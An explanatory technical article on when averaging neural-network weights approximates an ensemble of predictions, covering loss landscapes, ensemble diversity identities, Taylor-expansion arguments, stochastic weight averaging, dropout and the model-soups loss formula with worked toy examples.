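# Averaging weights instead of predictions: when one averaged neural network can stand in for an ensemble

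## Two ways to combine neural networks: averaging predictions and averaging weights

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. Its behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, usually end up about equally accurate but make different mistakes. To take advantage of this, an ensemble runs several such networks, called its members, on each input and averages their outputs. It is usually more accurate than its typical member, but the computation needed to run it grows with the number of members. Another method takes less computation by averaging the members' weights, number by number, and running only the resulting "averaged network". Depending on the conditions,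 this network's predictions can be nearly the same as the ensemble's or no better than guessing.

### A network and its loss landscape

Write a network as $f(x; w)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ is the full list of weights. A classifier returns one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{f_y(x;w)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x;w)}}$$

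Logits of 2 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Training also requires a measure of how bad a prediction is, usually the cross-entropy loss for classifiers, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the first class is correct and 2.13 if the second is. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes one small batch of examples at a time and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. The learning rate sets the size of the move.

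The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the network's weights, with the data fixed. For a network with two weights, we could draw it as terrain whose height is the loss. Real networks have millions of weights or more, but terrain terms still apply. A basin is a connected region of low loss in which the loss stays low along straight lines between good solutions.

Two good networks need not share a basin. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Halfway along the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, the test error reached 90%, the same as random guessing. They also found paths with a single bend that joined the same two networks and kept the loss low throughout. Good regions can therefore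 be connected even when the straight line between them crosses a ridge. The height of that ridge, called the loss barrier, is the largest amount by which the loss along the line exceeds the average of the two networks' own losses. When the barrier is close to zero, the pair has linear mode connectivity.

Flatness describes how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from a solution. Many researchers expect flat solutions to do better on new data, since a small mismatch between the training and test landscapes would raise the loss only slightly. However, two solutions that compute the same function can differ in flatness. For example, a toy network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, that computes $f(x) = a \cdot b \cdot x$ gives the same function at $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$, but adding 0.1 to $b$ changes the output by $0.1x$ in the first case and by $x$ in the second. Garipov and colleagues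 acknowledge a similar objection from Laurent Dinh and co-workers, who argued in 2017 that most notions of flatness cannot directly explain performance on new data.

### Why averaging predictions helps

The cleanest account of why ensembles work comes from predicting a single number. Let the members predict $p_1, \dots, p_n$, let $\bar p$ be their mean, and let $y$ be the truth. Then

$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

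The squared error of an ensemble that averages its members' predictions equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby derived this in 1994 in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* and called the variance "ambiguity". *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), a work on pooling the forecasts of several agents, gives a two-line proof. The proof starts from each member's error, $(p_i - \bar p) + (\bar p - y)$, where $p_i$ is the member's prediction, $\bar p$ is the ensemble's prediction, and $y$ is the target. When this is squared and averaged over the members, the cross term vanishes because the deviations $p_i - \bar p$ average to zero.

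Suppose two members predict 0.6 and 1.0 and the truth is 0.7. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, with a mean of 0.05. The ensemble predicts 0.8, and each member's prediction differs from that by 0.2, so the spread is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The identity gives an ensemble error of 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01, which matches $(0.8 - 0.7)^2$.

Since the spread is never negative, the ensemble's error is never larger than the average of its members' errors, but it can easily be larger than the best member's error. In the example, the ensemble ties with the member that predicted 0.6. If the truth were 0.65 instead, that member's error would be 0.0025 and the ensemble's would be 0.0225, nine times as large.

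The gain from averaging predictions comes entirely from disagreement among the networks. As Krogh and Vedelsby put it, a million identical networks hold no more information than one. To create disagreement, they trained five small networks on a square wave and withheld 40 of the 200 examples from each, a different 40 where possible. They had conjectured that the added disagreement would outweigh the harm to the individual networks from training on less data. In the experiment the two effects cancelled, and the ensemble's error was the same as when every network was trained on all the data.

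The identity holds for squared error and the ordinary mean, but Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) complain in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often cite it as the reason all ensembles work. They prove a counterpart for cross-entropy. The ensemble's loss again equals the members' mean loss minus a spread, which is now the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the ensemble and each member. This version requires combining the members by taking the normalized geometric mean of their probabilities, which is equivalent to averaging their logits.

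This rule doesn't hold for accuracy, because a majority vote can be less accurate than every classifier in it. For example, if three classifiers answer three yes-or-no questions and each gets only one right, a different one for each classifier, then each has an accuracy of 33%, but their majority vote gets all three questions wrong.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging logits

A classifier ensemble can therefore average at two points, after the softmax or before it:

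$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x; w_i)\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(x; w_i)\Big)$$

The original deep ensembles, whose members start from different random initializations, averaged probabilities, as *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) notes. Averaging logits instead can change the predicted class. Suppose three members give "cat" probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.001, and "dog" is the only other class. Averaging the probabilities gives "cat" 0.53, so the ensemble predicts "cat". Averaging the logits and converting the result back to a probability gives "cat" only 0.20, so the ensemble predicts "dog". Under logit averaging, a single member that is nearly certain against a class can outweigh the members that favor it.

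Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, prove that averaging probabilities and averaging logits both give the correct answer a log-probability at least as high as the members' average on every input. For probabilities, this is because the logarithm of a mean is at least the mean of the logarithms. Averaging logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each answer, then rescaling the results to sum to one. The logarithm of each geometric mean equals the members' average log-probability. Because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean, the geometric means sum to at most one, so rescaling cannot lower them.

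The best rule for averaging predictions depends on the data. Razafindralambo and colleagues tested a family of rules with a parameter $r$, where 0 is logit averaging and 1 is probability averaging, on ensembles of ten independently trained networks. The best setting was about 1.4 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes), between 0.3 and 0.5 on an unbalanced set of skin-lesion images, and between 0.6 and 1 on film reviews. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), logit averaging had the highest accuracy and probability averaging the lowest at every ensemble size from two to eight on one dataset. Rescaling each network's confidence before averaging probabilities recovered part of the difference. This is a special case, because the networks took different kinds of input and may well have differed in how overconfident they were.

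The distinction matters for weight averaging because, if the members share every layer except the last and the last layer is linear, averaging their weights gives exactly the average of their logits. The difficulties with weight averaging arise when the members' earlier layers also differ.

### Averaging the weights instead

For members with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the two combinations look almost alike:

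$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(x; w_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f\Big(x;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\Big)$$

An ensemble runs every member network and averages their predictions, while weight averaging averages the members' weights and runs the resulting network once. The two methods would give the same output if a network's output were linear in its weights. In a network with more than one layer it is not, because the weights of one layer multiply the results of the layer before, and because most networks also apply a nonlinear function between layers.

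The toy network $a \cdot b \cdot x$, with weights $(a, b)$, shows the difference. Members at $(1.1, 1.1)$ and $(0.9, 0.9)$ compute $1.21x$ and $0.81x$, so their ensemble computes $1.01x$. The averaged network is at $(1, 1)$ and computes $1.00x$. The members differ from each other by $0.40x$, but the ensemble and the averaged network differ by only $0.01x$. Members at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both compute exactly $x$, and so does their ensemble, but the averaged network is at $(0, 0)$ and outputs zero for every input. The averaged network can stand in for the ensemble when the members are close in weight space, because the difference between its output and the ensemble's shrinks with the square of the distance between members.

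### Where the substitution came from

Averaging weights is older than deep learning. Each step of SGD uses a small sample of the data, so its successive weights (the iterates) jitter around the minimum instead of settling on it. David Ruppert in 1988, and Boris Polyak with Anatoli Juditsky in 1992, analysed the effect of returning the mean of the iterates instead of the last one. According to *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Lakshmanan, 2026), the averaged iterate attains the best possible variance in the long run, even with fairly large steps, provided that the problem has a unique minimum and meets some smoothness and step-size conditions. The classical theory relies on convexity, which means that the loss is bowl-shaped and a straight line between any two points on its surface never dips below it. On such a loss, the average of several solutions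 never has a higher loss than the solutions have on average. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and averaging remained a minor smoothing trick in their training.

Other researchers were trying to reduce the computation needed to train ensembles. In *Snapshot Ensembles*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2017) collected all the members from a single training run. They credit Swann and Allinson (1998) and Xie and colleagues (2013) with earlier attempts to build ensembles from parts of a run. In a typical case, they divided 300 epochs, or passes through the training data, into six cycles. Each cycle began with a high learning rate, which moved the network away from its current solution, and ended with a rate near zero, which let it converge to a new one. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, at the end of each cycle and averaged the probabilities predicted by the last few checkpoints.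 On CIFAR-100, a 100-layer network had 19.25% error as a single model and 17.41% as a snapshot ensemble, with the same amount of training.

Garipov and colleagues then showed that the jumps between checkpoints could be much smaller. Their method, Fast Geometric Ensembling, trains a network normally for about 80% of the usual time and then runs cycles of only two to four epochs. For a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, consecutive checkpoints were about 7 apart in weight space, compared with about 40 for snapshots. These closer checkpoints still gave different answers on 14.57% of test images, compared with 19.97% for two independently trained networks. With the same total training time as one network, Fast Geometric Ensembling had an error of 20.2%, compared with 20.9% for snapshots and 21.5% for the single network.

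In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) plotted the test error on the plane through three checkpoints that were close together. All three were near the edge of a low-error region, and the error was lower towards the middle. They averaged the checkpoints' weights to reach the middle, and named the method stochastic weight averaging. The averaged network was in the same basin as the ordinary SGD solution, but in a flatter part of it.

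### Three claims that often run together

People who recommend weight averaging may have any of three claims in mind, and the evidence for each is different.

The most modest claim is that the averaged network is no worse than its average member. An ensemble provably has this property for squared error and cross-entropy. The averaged network has no such guarantee outside the convex case, and the VGG-16 midpoint, with 90% error, is a counterexample. Within a single run, the claim can hold by a large margin. Izmailov and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs at a constant learning rate and averaged the weights from epoch 140 onwards. The individual checkpoints stayed at about 65% accuracy, while the averaged network reached 81.7%.

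A different claim is that the averaged network predicts like the ensemble of the same members, which one can check without knowing the correct answers. For a run of Fast Geometric Ensembling, Izmailov and colleagues found that the averaged network and the ensemble gave the same label to 95.26% of test images, while consecutive members agreed on at most 87.33%. Agreement with this ensemble does not imply agreement with a deep ensemble, which Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, rate as the gold standard for judging how far to trust a prediction. A deep ensemble's members are trained independently and disagree more than members from one run do, so even an averaged network that matched the single-run ensemble perfectly would not reflect that greater disagreement.

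The strongest claim is that the averaged network beats its best member. The run with a constant learning rate seems to support this, with a gain of about 16 points, but its members were poor because the learning rate never fell. The same architecture reached 80.82% after 200 epochs of conventional training, so the averaged network was only about one point better than a fully trained one. Matching the ensemble also does not guarantee beating the best member. If two members predict 0.6 and 1.0 and the true value is 0.65, a network that matched the ensemble exactly would predict 0.8, which is further from the true value than 0.6.

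## Why nearby weights give nearly the same answer as an ensemble

A multilayer network's output is not linear in its weights, but any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region. Izmailov and colleagues used this fact to explain why averaging the weights of checkpoints from one training run gives a network that predicts much like the ensemble of those checkpoints. They used a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its value there, plus its slope times the distance moved, plus smaller corrections.

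### The first-order terms cancel

Fix one input, and let $f(w)$ be a single number that the network outputs for it, such as the probability of "cat". Let $\bar w$ be the mean of the members' weights and $d_i = w_i - \bar w$ the deviation of member $i$ from that mean, a list with one entry per weight. Expanding $f$ around $\bar w$ gives

$$f(w_i) = f(\bar w) + \nabla f(\bar w) \cdot d_i + O(\|d_i\|^2)$$

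The gradient $\nabla f(\bar w)$ lists how fast the output changes as each weight moves. The dot product multiplies each of these slopes by the matching entry of the deviation and adds the results. The last term is the remainder, which shrinks at least as fast as the square of the deviation's length.

Averaging this equation over the members gives the ensemble's output:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(w_i) = f(\bar w) + \nabla f(\bar w) \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i\Big) + O(\Delta^2)$$

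Here $\Delta$ is the length of the longest deviation. Deviations from a mean sum to zero. For example, if three members have the values 2, 3 and 7 for some weight, the mean is 4 and the deviations are −2, −1 and 3. The middle term therefore vanishes whatever the gradient is, so the ensemble differs from the averaged network by only $O(\Delta^2)$.

Between two members, the slopes do not cancel:

$$f(w_i) - f(w_j) = \nabla f(\bar w) \cdot (d_i - d_j) + O(\Delta^2)$$

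Halving each member's distance from their mean weights roughly halves the differences between their predictions, but it cuts the gap between the ensemble's prediction and the averaged network's to about a quarter. Members that are close together can therefore disagree noticeably while the averaged network stays very near their ensemble.

The models can be averaged in unequal proportions, as long as the proportions are the same for weights and predictions. *Rewarded soups* (2023) applies the argument to two models fine-tuned for different rewards and mixed in any proportion. If an ensemble's prediction is 70% one model's and 30% the other's, the corresponding network's weights are mixed in the same 70/30 ratio.

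### The leading remainder

Carrying the expansion one order further gives the size of the gap, to a first approximation:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(w_i) - f(\bar w) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i d_i^{\top} H d_i$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output at $\bar w$. Each entry is the rate at which the slope along one weight changes as another weight moves. The product $d_i^{\top} H d_i$ is the output's curvature along member $i$'s deviation, multiplied by the square of the deviation's length. A positive product raises the ensemble's output relative to the averaged network's.

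This curvature is different from the curvature of the loss, which is what flatness refers to. Either can be zero when the other is not. A one-weight model $f = w \cdot x$ has a squared error of $(wx - y)^2$, whose second derivative is $2x^2$, so large inputs can make the loss arbitrarily sharp. But the output is linear in $w$, so $H$ is zero and averaging the weights gives exactly the same result as averaging the predictions. The toy network $a \cdot b \cdot x$ shows the reverse. At $x = 1$, moving from $(1, 1)$ to $(1+t, 1-t)$ changes the output to $1 - t^2$, which has a second derivative of −2. If the correct answer is 1, the squared error is $t^4$, whose second derivative at $t = 0$ is zero.

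Because the sum is divided by $n$, the gap does not shrink as the ensemble grows. A hundred members leave about the same gap as two if they are equally scattered.

For two members an exact formula exists. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman and colleagues derive it for the logits. With weights $w_0$ and $w_1$, a share $\alpha$ for the second member and $\delta = w_1 - w_0$, the gap is

$$(1-\alpha) f(w_0) + \alpha f(w_1) - f(w_\alpha) = \int_0^1 \delta^{\top} H(\tau)\, \delta \; \min\{(1-\alpha)\tau,\; \alpha(1-\tau)\}\, d\tau$$

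where $w_\alpha$ is the averaged network and $H(\tau)$ is the second derivative of the output at a fraction $\tau$ of the way from $w_0$ to $w_1$. Curvature anywhere on the line between the members contributes to the gap. It counts most at the averaged network and not at all at the two members. If the curvature is about the same all along the line, the integral reduces to $\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$. The factor in front is 0.125 for equal shares and 0.045 for a 90–10 split, so an averaged network that leans heavily on one member follows its ensemble more closely.

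### The toy network, with numbers

With $x = 1$, the toy network computes $f = a \cdot b$. Its mixed second derivative in $a$ and $b$ is 1 and its other second derivatives are 0, so $d^{\top} H d$ is twice the product of the deviations in $a$ and $b$. All higher derivatives are zero, so the leading remainder is the whole gap.

| Members $(a, b)$ | Members' outputs | Ensemble | Averaged network | Ensemble minus averaged network |
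|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9) | 1.21 and 0.81 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| (1.2, 1.2) and (0.8, 0.8) | 1.44 and 0.64 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| (3, 1/3) and (1/3, 3) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 2.78 | −1.78 |

In the first row the deviations are $(0.1, 0.1)$ and $(-0.1, -0.1)$. Each gives $d^{\top} H d = 0.02$, and dividing their sum, 0.04, by $2n = 4$ gives the 0.01 in the table. Doubling the deviations doubles the difference between the members from 0.40 to 0.80 and quadruples the gap.

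In the third row the deviations are as long as in the first, but the members all give the same output, and the averaged network's output still differs from it. The gradient at $(1, 1)$ is $(1, 1)$, and its dot product with $(0.1, -0.1)$ is zero, so the members have no first-order difference, and only the second-order gap between the ensemble and the averaged network remains. The claim that members differ from each other more than the ensemble differs from the averaged network therefore assumes that the deviations have some component along the gradient.

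The last row is a more extreme case of the same situation, where averaging the weights fails badly. Both members compute exactly $x$, one with a large first weight and a small second one, the other with the sizes swapped. The mean of their weights is $(5/3, 5/3)$, so the averaged network multiplies its input by 2.78.

### Models for which the two averages coincide

If the output is linear in the weights, $H$ is zero and there is no gap, however far apart the members are. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman et al., 2021) proved that the output only needs to be linear along the straight line between the members.

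The simplest real example is softmax regression, a classifier with a single layer. Its logits are weighted sums of the inputs, so averaging the weights averages the logits exactly, but not the probabilities. Suppose two such classifiers give "cat" logits of 4 and 0 for a photograph, and both give "dog" a logit of 0. Their probabilities for "cat" are 0.98 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.74. The averaged classifier has a "cat" logit of 2 and a probability of 0.88, which is the same as the logit ensemble's but 0.14 higher than the probability ensemble's.

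The gap between the averaged network and the ensemble depends on which output $f$ stands for. Izmailov and colleagues used the probability of a class, and Wortsman and colleagues used the logits. The first-order terms cancel either way, but for probabilities the softmax adds its own curvature to the remainder.

A deep network can be made linear on purpose. *Tangent Model Composition for Ensembling and Continual Fine-tuning* (2023) replaces a pretrained network with its first-order Taylor expansion around the pretrained weights $w_0$:

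$$h_\delta(x) = f(x; w_0) + \nabla f(x; w_0) \cdot \delta$$

Training changes only $\delta$. Since the model is linear in $\delta$, an ensemble of such models gives the same output as one model with the averaged $\delta$. Standard losses are also convex in $\delta$, so the averaged model's loss is never higher than the average of the members' losses. One forward pass is enough to compute the gradient term. *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal* (2023) trains up to 50 image classifiers of this kind on separate portions of a dataset and merges them into one, with a much smaller loss of accuracy than when it merges ordinary networks in the same way. The equality holds only for linearized models, which may be less accurate than the full networks they approximate.

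Ordinary training might also make a network behave almost linearly on its own. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024), Jeffares and colleagues consider two copies of a network that split from a common checkpoint and continue training separately. If the gradient of the output with respect to the weights has stopped changing by the split, both copies move only in directions along which the output does not curve. The second-order term is then close to zero even if the copies end up far apart, so the averaged network and the ensemble give nearly identical predictions.

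Jeffares and colleagues tested whether stable gradients explain why averaging works, using a 20-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Averaging started to work at about the point in training when the gradients became more stable, especially those of the last layer. But some gradients in other layers kept changing, so the network was never fully linear in its weights. In a copy pretrained on photographs of house numbers, averaging worked better and the gradients of the hidden and final layers were steadier, but those of the batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, changed more. They concluded that stable gradients cannot fully explain why averaging works.

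Fine-tuning is the most favourable case for linearity because it usually leaves the weights near their starting point. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned language model and its linear approximation. As evidence against linearity, Jeffares and colleagues cite work by Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard on fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. The copies' weight changes could be added together successfully even though their gradients were not constant.

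### Dropout's weight-scaling rule

Dropout, a widely used training method, relied on the same substitution years before stochastic weight averaging, as Izmailov and colleagues point out. It switches off a random selection of a network's units, typically half, each time the network processes a training example. Each selection leaves a different sub-network, and all the sub-networks share one set of weights. Ideally the finished system would average the predictions of all the sub-networks, but a network with 1,000 units has $2^{1000}$ of them, too many to run. Instead, the full network runs once with its weights multiplied by the probability of keeping a unit.

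*Maxout Networks* (Goodfellow et al., 2013) explains that halving the weights exactly averages the sub-networks of a single softmax layer if their predictions are combined by the normalized geometric mean, which is the same as averaging their logits. Suppose two units add 3 and 1 to a class's logit. The four sub-networks that keep or drop each unit give logits of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which average 2. Halving the weights also gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. In deeper networks, the rule is only approximate.

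The Taylor argument does not explain why the approximation works for dropout, because the members' weights are not close to each other. A unit's outgoing weight is $w$ when the unit is on and effectively zero when it is off, so it always differs from the mean, $w/2$, by $w/2$. The approximation still works, at least in small networks. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) tested it on networks small enough to run every sub-network. Across seven tasks, with 50 networks trained for each, the single network with scaled weights had a test error very similar to that of the exact geometric mean of the sub-networks' predictions. *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* (2016) still described the quality of the approximation as "largely unknown" and proposed a way to control the gap during training.

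### A test on CIFAR-100

Izmailov and colleagues tested their argument on a 164-layer network. They ran Fast Geometric Ensembling for 20 epochs, collected the checkpoints, and compared class probabilities on the test images.

| Comparison | Average distance between probabilities | Same predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| One member and the next | 0.126 | at most 87.33% |
| Averaged network and ensemble | 0.079 | 95.26% |

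The averaged network is closer to the ensemble than consecutive members are to each other, as the argument predicts.

But the test is weaker support than it may look. The averaged network's distance from the ensemble, 0.079, is 63% of the distance between members, 0.126, whereas in the first row of the toy table the gap was only 2.5% of the difference between the members. If second-order effects are this large relative to first-order ones, the checkpoints are too far apart for the second-order terms to be negligible. The comparison also favours the averaged network, because any member tends to be closer to the ensemble than to another member. If the members' probabilities scattered independently around a common centre, a typical member would be about $0.126/\sqrt{2} = 0.089$ from that centre, which is only slightly more than 0.079. The measured distance from each member to the ensemble would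 be a better baseline. The test also covers only one set of checkpoints at one spacing, so it cannot show whether the gap shrinks with the square of the distance.

### How small the distance must be

The derivation shows how the gap changes as the members approach each other, but it gives no constant, so we can't calculate the size of the gap at any particular distance from it. Garipov and colleagues measured distances of about 7 between checkpoints from Fast Geometric Ensembling, and the derivation doesn't establish whether 7 is small. Distance in weight space also has no fixed meaning, because a step of the same length can change the outputs of two equivalent networks by very different amounts.

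*Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) tested how far linear behaviour extends by changing the weights of one layer in Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, and comparing the actual change in a logit with the first-order prediction. The two agreed closely for steps of length up to 0.01, but the prediction broke down at 0.1. These steps followed the gradient, the direction in which the logit changes fastest, so their lengths don't translate directly into distances between checkpoints.

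*First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) measured how the loss, rather than the output, changed as the weights of several trained language models were moved along the loss gradient on five tasks. The loss was close to linear up to a step of 0.01 in all 15 combinations of model and task, but in 11 of them it no longer was by 0.3. In one combination it was still close to linear at a step of 1, a hundred times the shortest range. A safe distance for one network and task may therefore be far too long for another.

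*Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) tests how well a second-order term predicts the rise in loss on one task when the weight change learned for another task is added. The median error was 2.9% when a tenth of that change was added. It rose to 22% with the full change, and a tenth of the errors exceeded 62%. The leading remainder is probably a rough guide for the output too when members are a realistic distance apart, because the higher-order terms it leaves out grow faster with distance.

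The derivation also assumes that the output is smooth in the weights, but many networks use the ReLU activation function, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU has a kink at zero, where it has no second derivative. If a unit receives 0.3 in one ensemble member and −0.1 in another, its outputs are 0.3 and 0, which average 0.15. Given the average input of 0.1, the unit outputs 0.1. The two results are equal when both inputs are positive or both are negative.

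The square law still holds on average. If the members' inputs to a unit lie a distance $s$ on either side of their mean, and that mean is equally likely to be anywhere between $-k$ and $k$, the average gap is $s^2/4k$ for $s$ smaller than $k$. This is because inputs that are close together rarely fall on opposite sides of the kink, and the gap is small when they do. *M-Loss* (2026) makes a similar calculation for fine-tuned models, where fine-tuning shifts the inputs by much less than their range. It attributes the gap between averaged weights and averaged outputs to the activation functions, which introduce small discrepancies that accumulate from layer to layer. This explanation is incomplete, because the toy network has a gap without any activation function. That gap comes from multiplying one layer's weight by the other's.

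In practice the match can extend beyond what the derivation covers. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that if all the members were fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, the signals at every layer of the averaged network are approximately the average of the members' signals. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) restated the Taylor argument in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, calling the requirement that members be close "locality". They then relaxed it, requiring only that the loss stay low on the lines between members. They trained image classifiers on clip art, product pictures and photographs, and tested them on artworks. In groups of two to nine members, the averaged network was consistently slightly more accurate than the ensemble. This is looser evidence of a match than the label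 agreement on CIFAR-100, because two classifiers can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. When the training settings varied too widely, or the members' final layers started from different weights, the averaged network could be less accurate than its own members.

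## From predictions to loss: when the averaged network beats or trails the ensemble

The Taylor argument does not determine whether the averaged network or the ensemble has the lower loss. Ramé and colleagues extended the argument from predictions to the loss and found that the two losses also differ by only $O(\Delta^2)$, which limits the size of the difference but does not give its sign. In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation that gives the sign for two members and the cross-entropy loss.

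Even if the error curve on the line between two networks is bowl-shaped, their average may not make fewer errors than both, because the bottom of the bowl may lie at one end. Ensembles of neural networks often beat both members, so an averaged network that matches its ensemble should beat them too.

### The formula

Let $w_0$ and $w_1$ be the members' weights, and let the second member have a share $\alpha$ in both the averaged network and the logit ensemble. Then

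$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ens}} \;\approx\; \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}}{d\alpha^2} \;+\; \beta^2\, \mathbb{E}_x \operatorname{Var}_{Y \sim p(x)}\big[\Delta_Y(x)\big]\right)$$

A negative result means the averaged network has the lower loss. The first term in the bracket is minus the curvature of the loss along the straight line between the members, measured at the averaged network. If the loss curves upward there, as at the bottom of a valley, this term is negative and favors the averaged network.

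The second term measures how much the members disagree. $\Delta(x) = f(x; w_1) - f(x; w_0)$ is the difference between the members' logits for each class. The variance for one input is the variance of $\Delta_Y$ when the class $Y$ is drawn at random with the probabilities $p(x)$ that the averaged network assigns. $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages this variance over inputs. The calibration factor $\beta$ multiplies all the logits of both predictors, which makes them more or less confident without changing the class they predict. It can stay at 1 for now.

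With equal shares, the factor in front is 1/8:

| Curvature of the loss | Softmax variance | Averaged network's loss minus ensemble's | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.0375 | averaged network |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | neither |
| 0 | 0.1 | +0.0125 | ensemble |
| −0.2 | 0.1 | +0.0375 | ensemble |

In the last row the averaged network is on a hump between its members.

The variance is never negative, so the second term always helps the ensemble. The size of the variance depends on how confident the averaged network is. Suppose the only classes are "cat" and "dog", and the members' "cat" logits differ by 1 while their "dog" logits agree. The variance is then $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of "cat". It is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so the same disagreement matters 25 times less at $p = 0.99$ than at $p = 0.5$. The variance is just as small when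 the network is 99% confident in the wrong class, because the correct answers enter the formula only through the curvature.

### Deriving it

Fix one input, and let $g(\alpha)$ be the averaged network's logits as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. This is a curve that starts at one member's logits and ends at the other's. The ensemble's logits lie on the chord, the straight line between the same two endpoints. In this notation, the earlier approximation for the logit gap, which assumes a roughly constant bend, becomes

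$$(1-\alpha)\,g(0) + \alpha\, g(1) - g(\alpha) \;\approx\; \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\, g''(\alpha)$$

For example, if $g = \alpha^2$, the chord is $\alpha$, the gap is $\alpha - \alpha^2$, and the right-hand side is also $\alpha - \alpha^2$ because $g'' = 2$.

The next step turns this gap in logits into a gap in loss. Write $\ell$ for the cross-entropy as a function of the logits. A small change in the logits changes the loss by the gradient $\nabla \ell$ times that change, so

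$$\ell_{\text{avg}} - \ell_{\text{ens}} \;\approx\; -\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\, \nabla \ell \cdot g''(\alpha)$$

The chain rule expresses $\nabla \ell \cdot g''$ in terms of the curvature of the loss:

$$\frac{d^2}{d\alpha^2}\, \ell(g(\alpha)) \;=\; g'^{\top} S\, g' \;+\; \nabla \ell \cdot g''$$

The loss along the line can curve for two reasons. The cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits, which gives the term with $S$, its matrix of second derivatives. The logits may also change nonlinearly with the weights, which gives the other term. Only this nonlinearity makes the averaged network differ from the ensemble, so the curvature from $S$ must be subtracted from the total.

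For cross-entropy, $S = \operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}$, where $p$ is the list of softmax probabilities. This is the covariance matrix of a random draw of one class $Y$ from $p$, so $v^{\top} S v$ is the variance of $v_Y$ for any list of numbers $v$. Setting $v = g'$, the slope of the logits, gives the variance in the formula, except that Wortsman and colleagues replace the slope at one point with $\Delta$, the total change in the logits from one member to the other. Substituting and averaging over inputs gives the result. Scaling the logits by $\beta$ also scales $\Delta$ by $\beta$, so the variance gains a factor of $\beta^2$.

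The derivation assumes that the gap between the two sets of logits is small, that the logits curve at a constant rate, and that their slope at the averaged network is close to their average slope. These assumptions are accurate when the logits are nearly linear along the line.

We can check this by hand with the toy network $a \cdot b \cdot x$. Suppose its output at $x = 1$ is the "cat" logit and the "dog" logit is fixed at 0. With the same members as before, $(1.1, 1.1)$ and $(0.9, 0.9)$, the "cat" logit is 1.01 for the ensemble and 1.00 for the averaged network.

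| Correct class | Curvature | Variance | Formula | Exact difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.0099 | 0.0315 | +0.0027 | +0.0027 |
| dog | 0.0899 | 0.0315 | −0.0073 | −0.0073 |

The members and their disagreement are the same in both rows. The ensemble leans slightly more towards "cat", which helps when the photograph shows a cat and hurts when it shows a dog.

### A flat loss does not make the network linear

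If the logits are linear along the line, $g''$ is zero. The curvature of the loss then equals the softmax variance, so the two terms cancel and the averaged network and the ensemble have the same loss. This holds exactly for the linearized models in *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal*.

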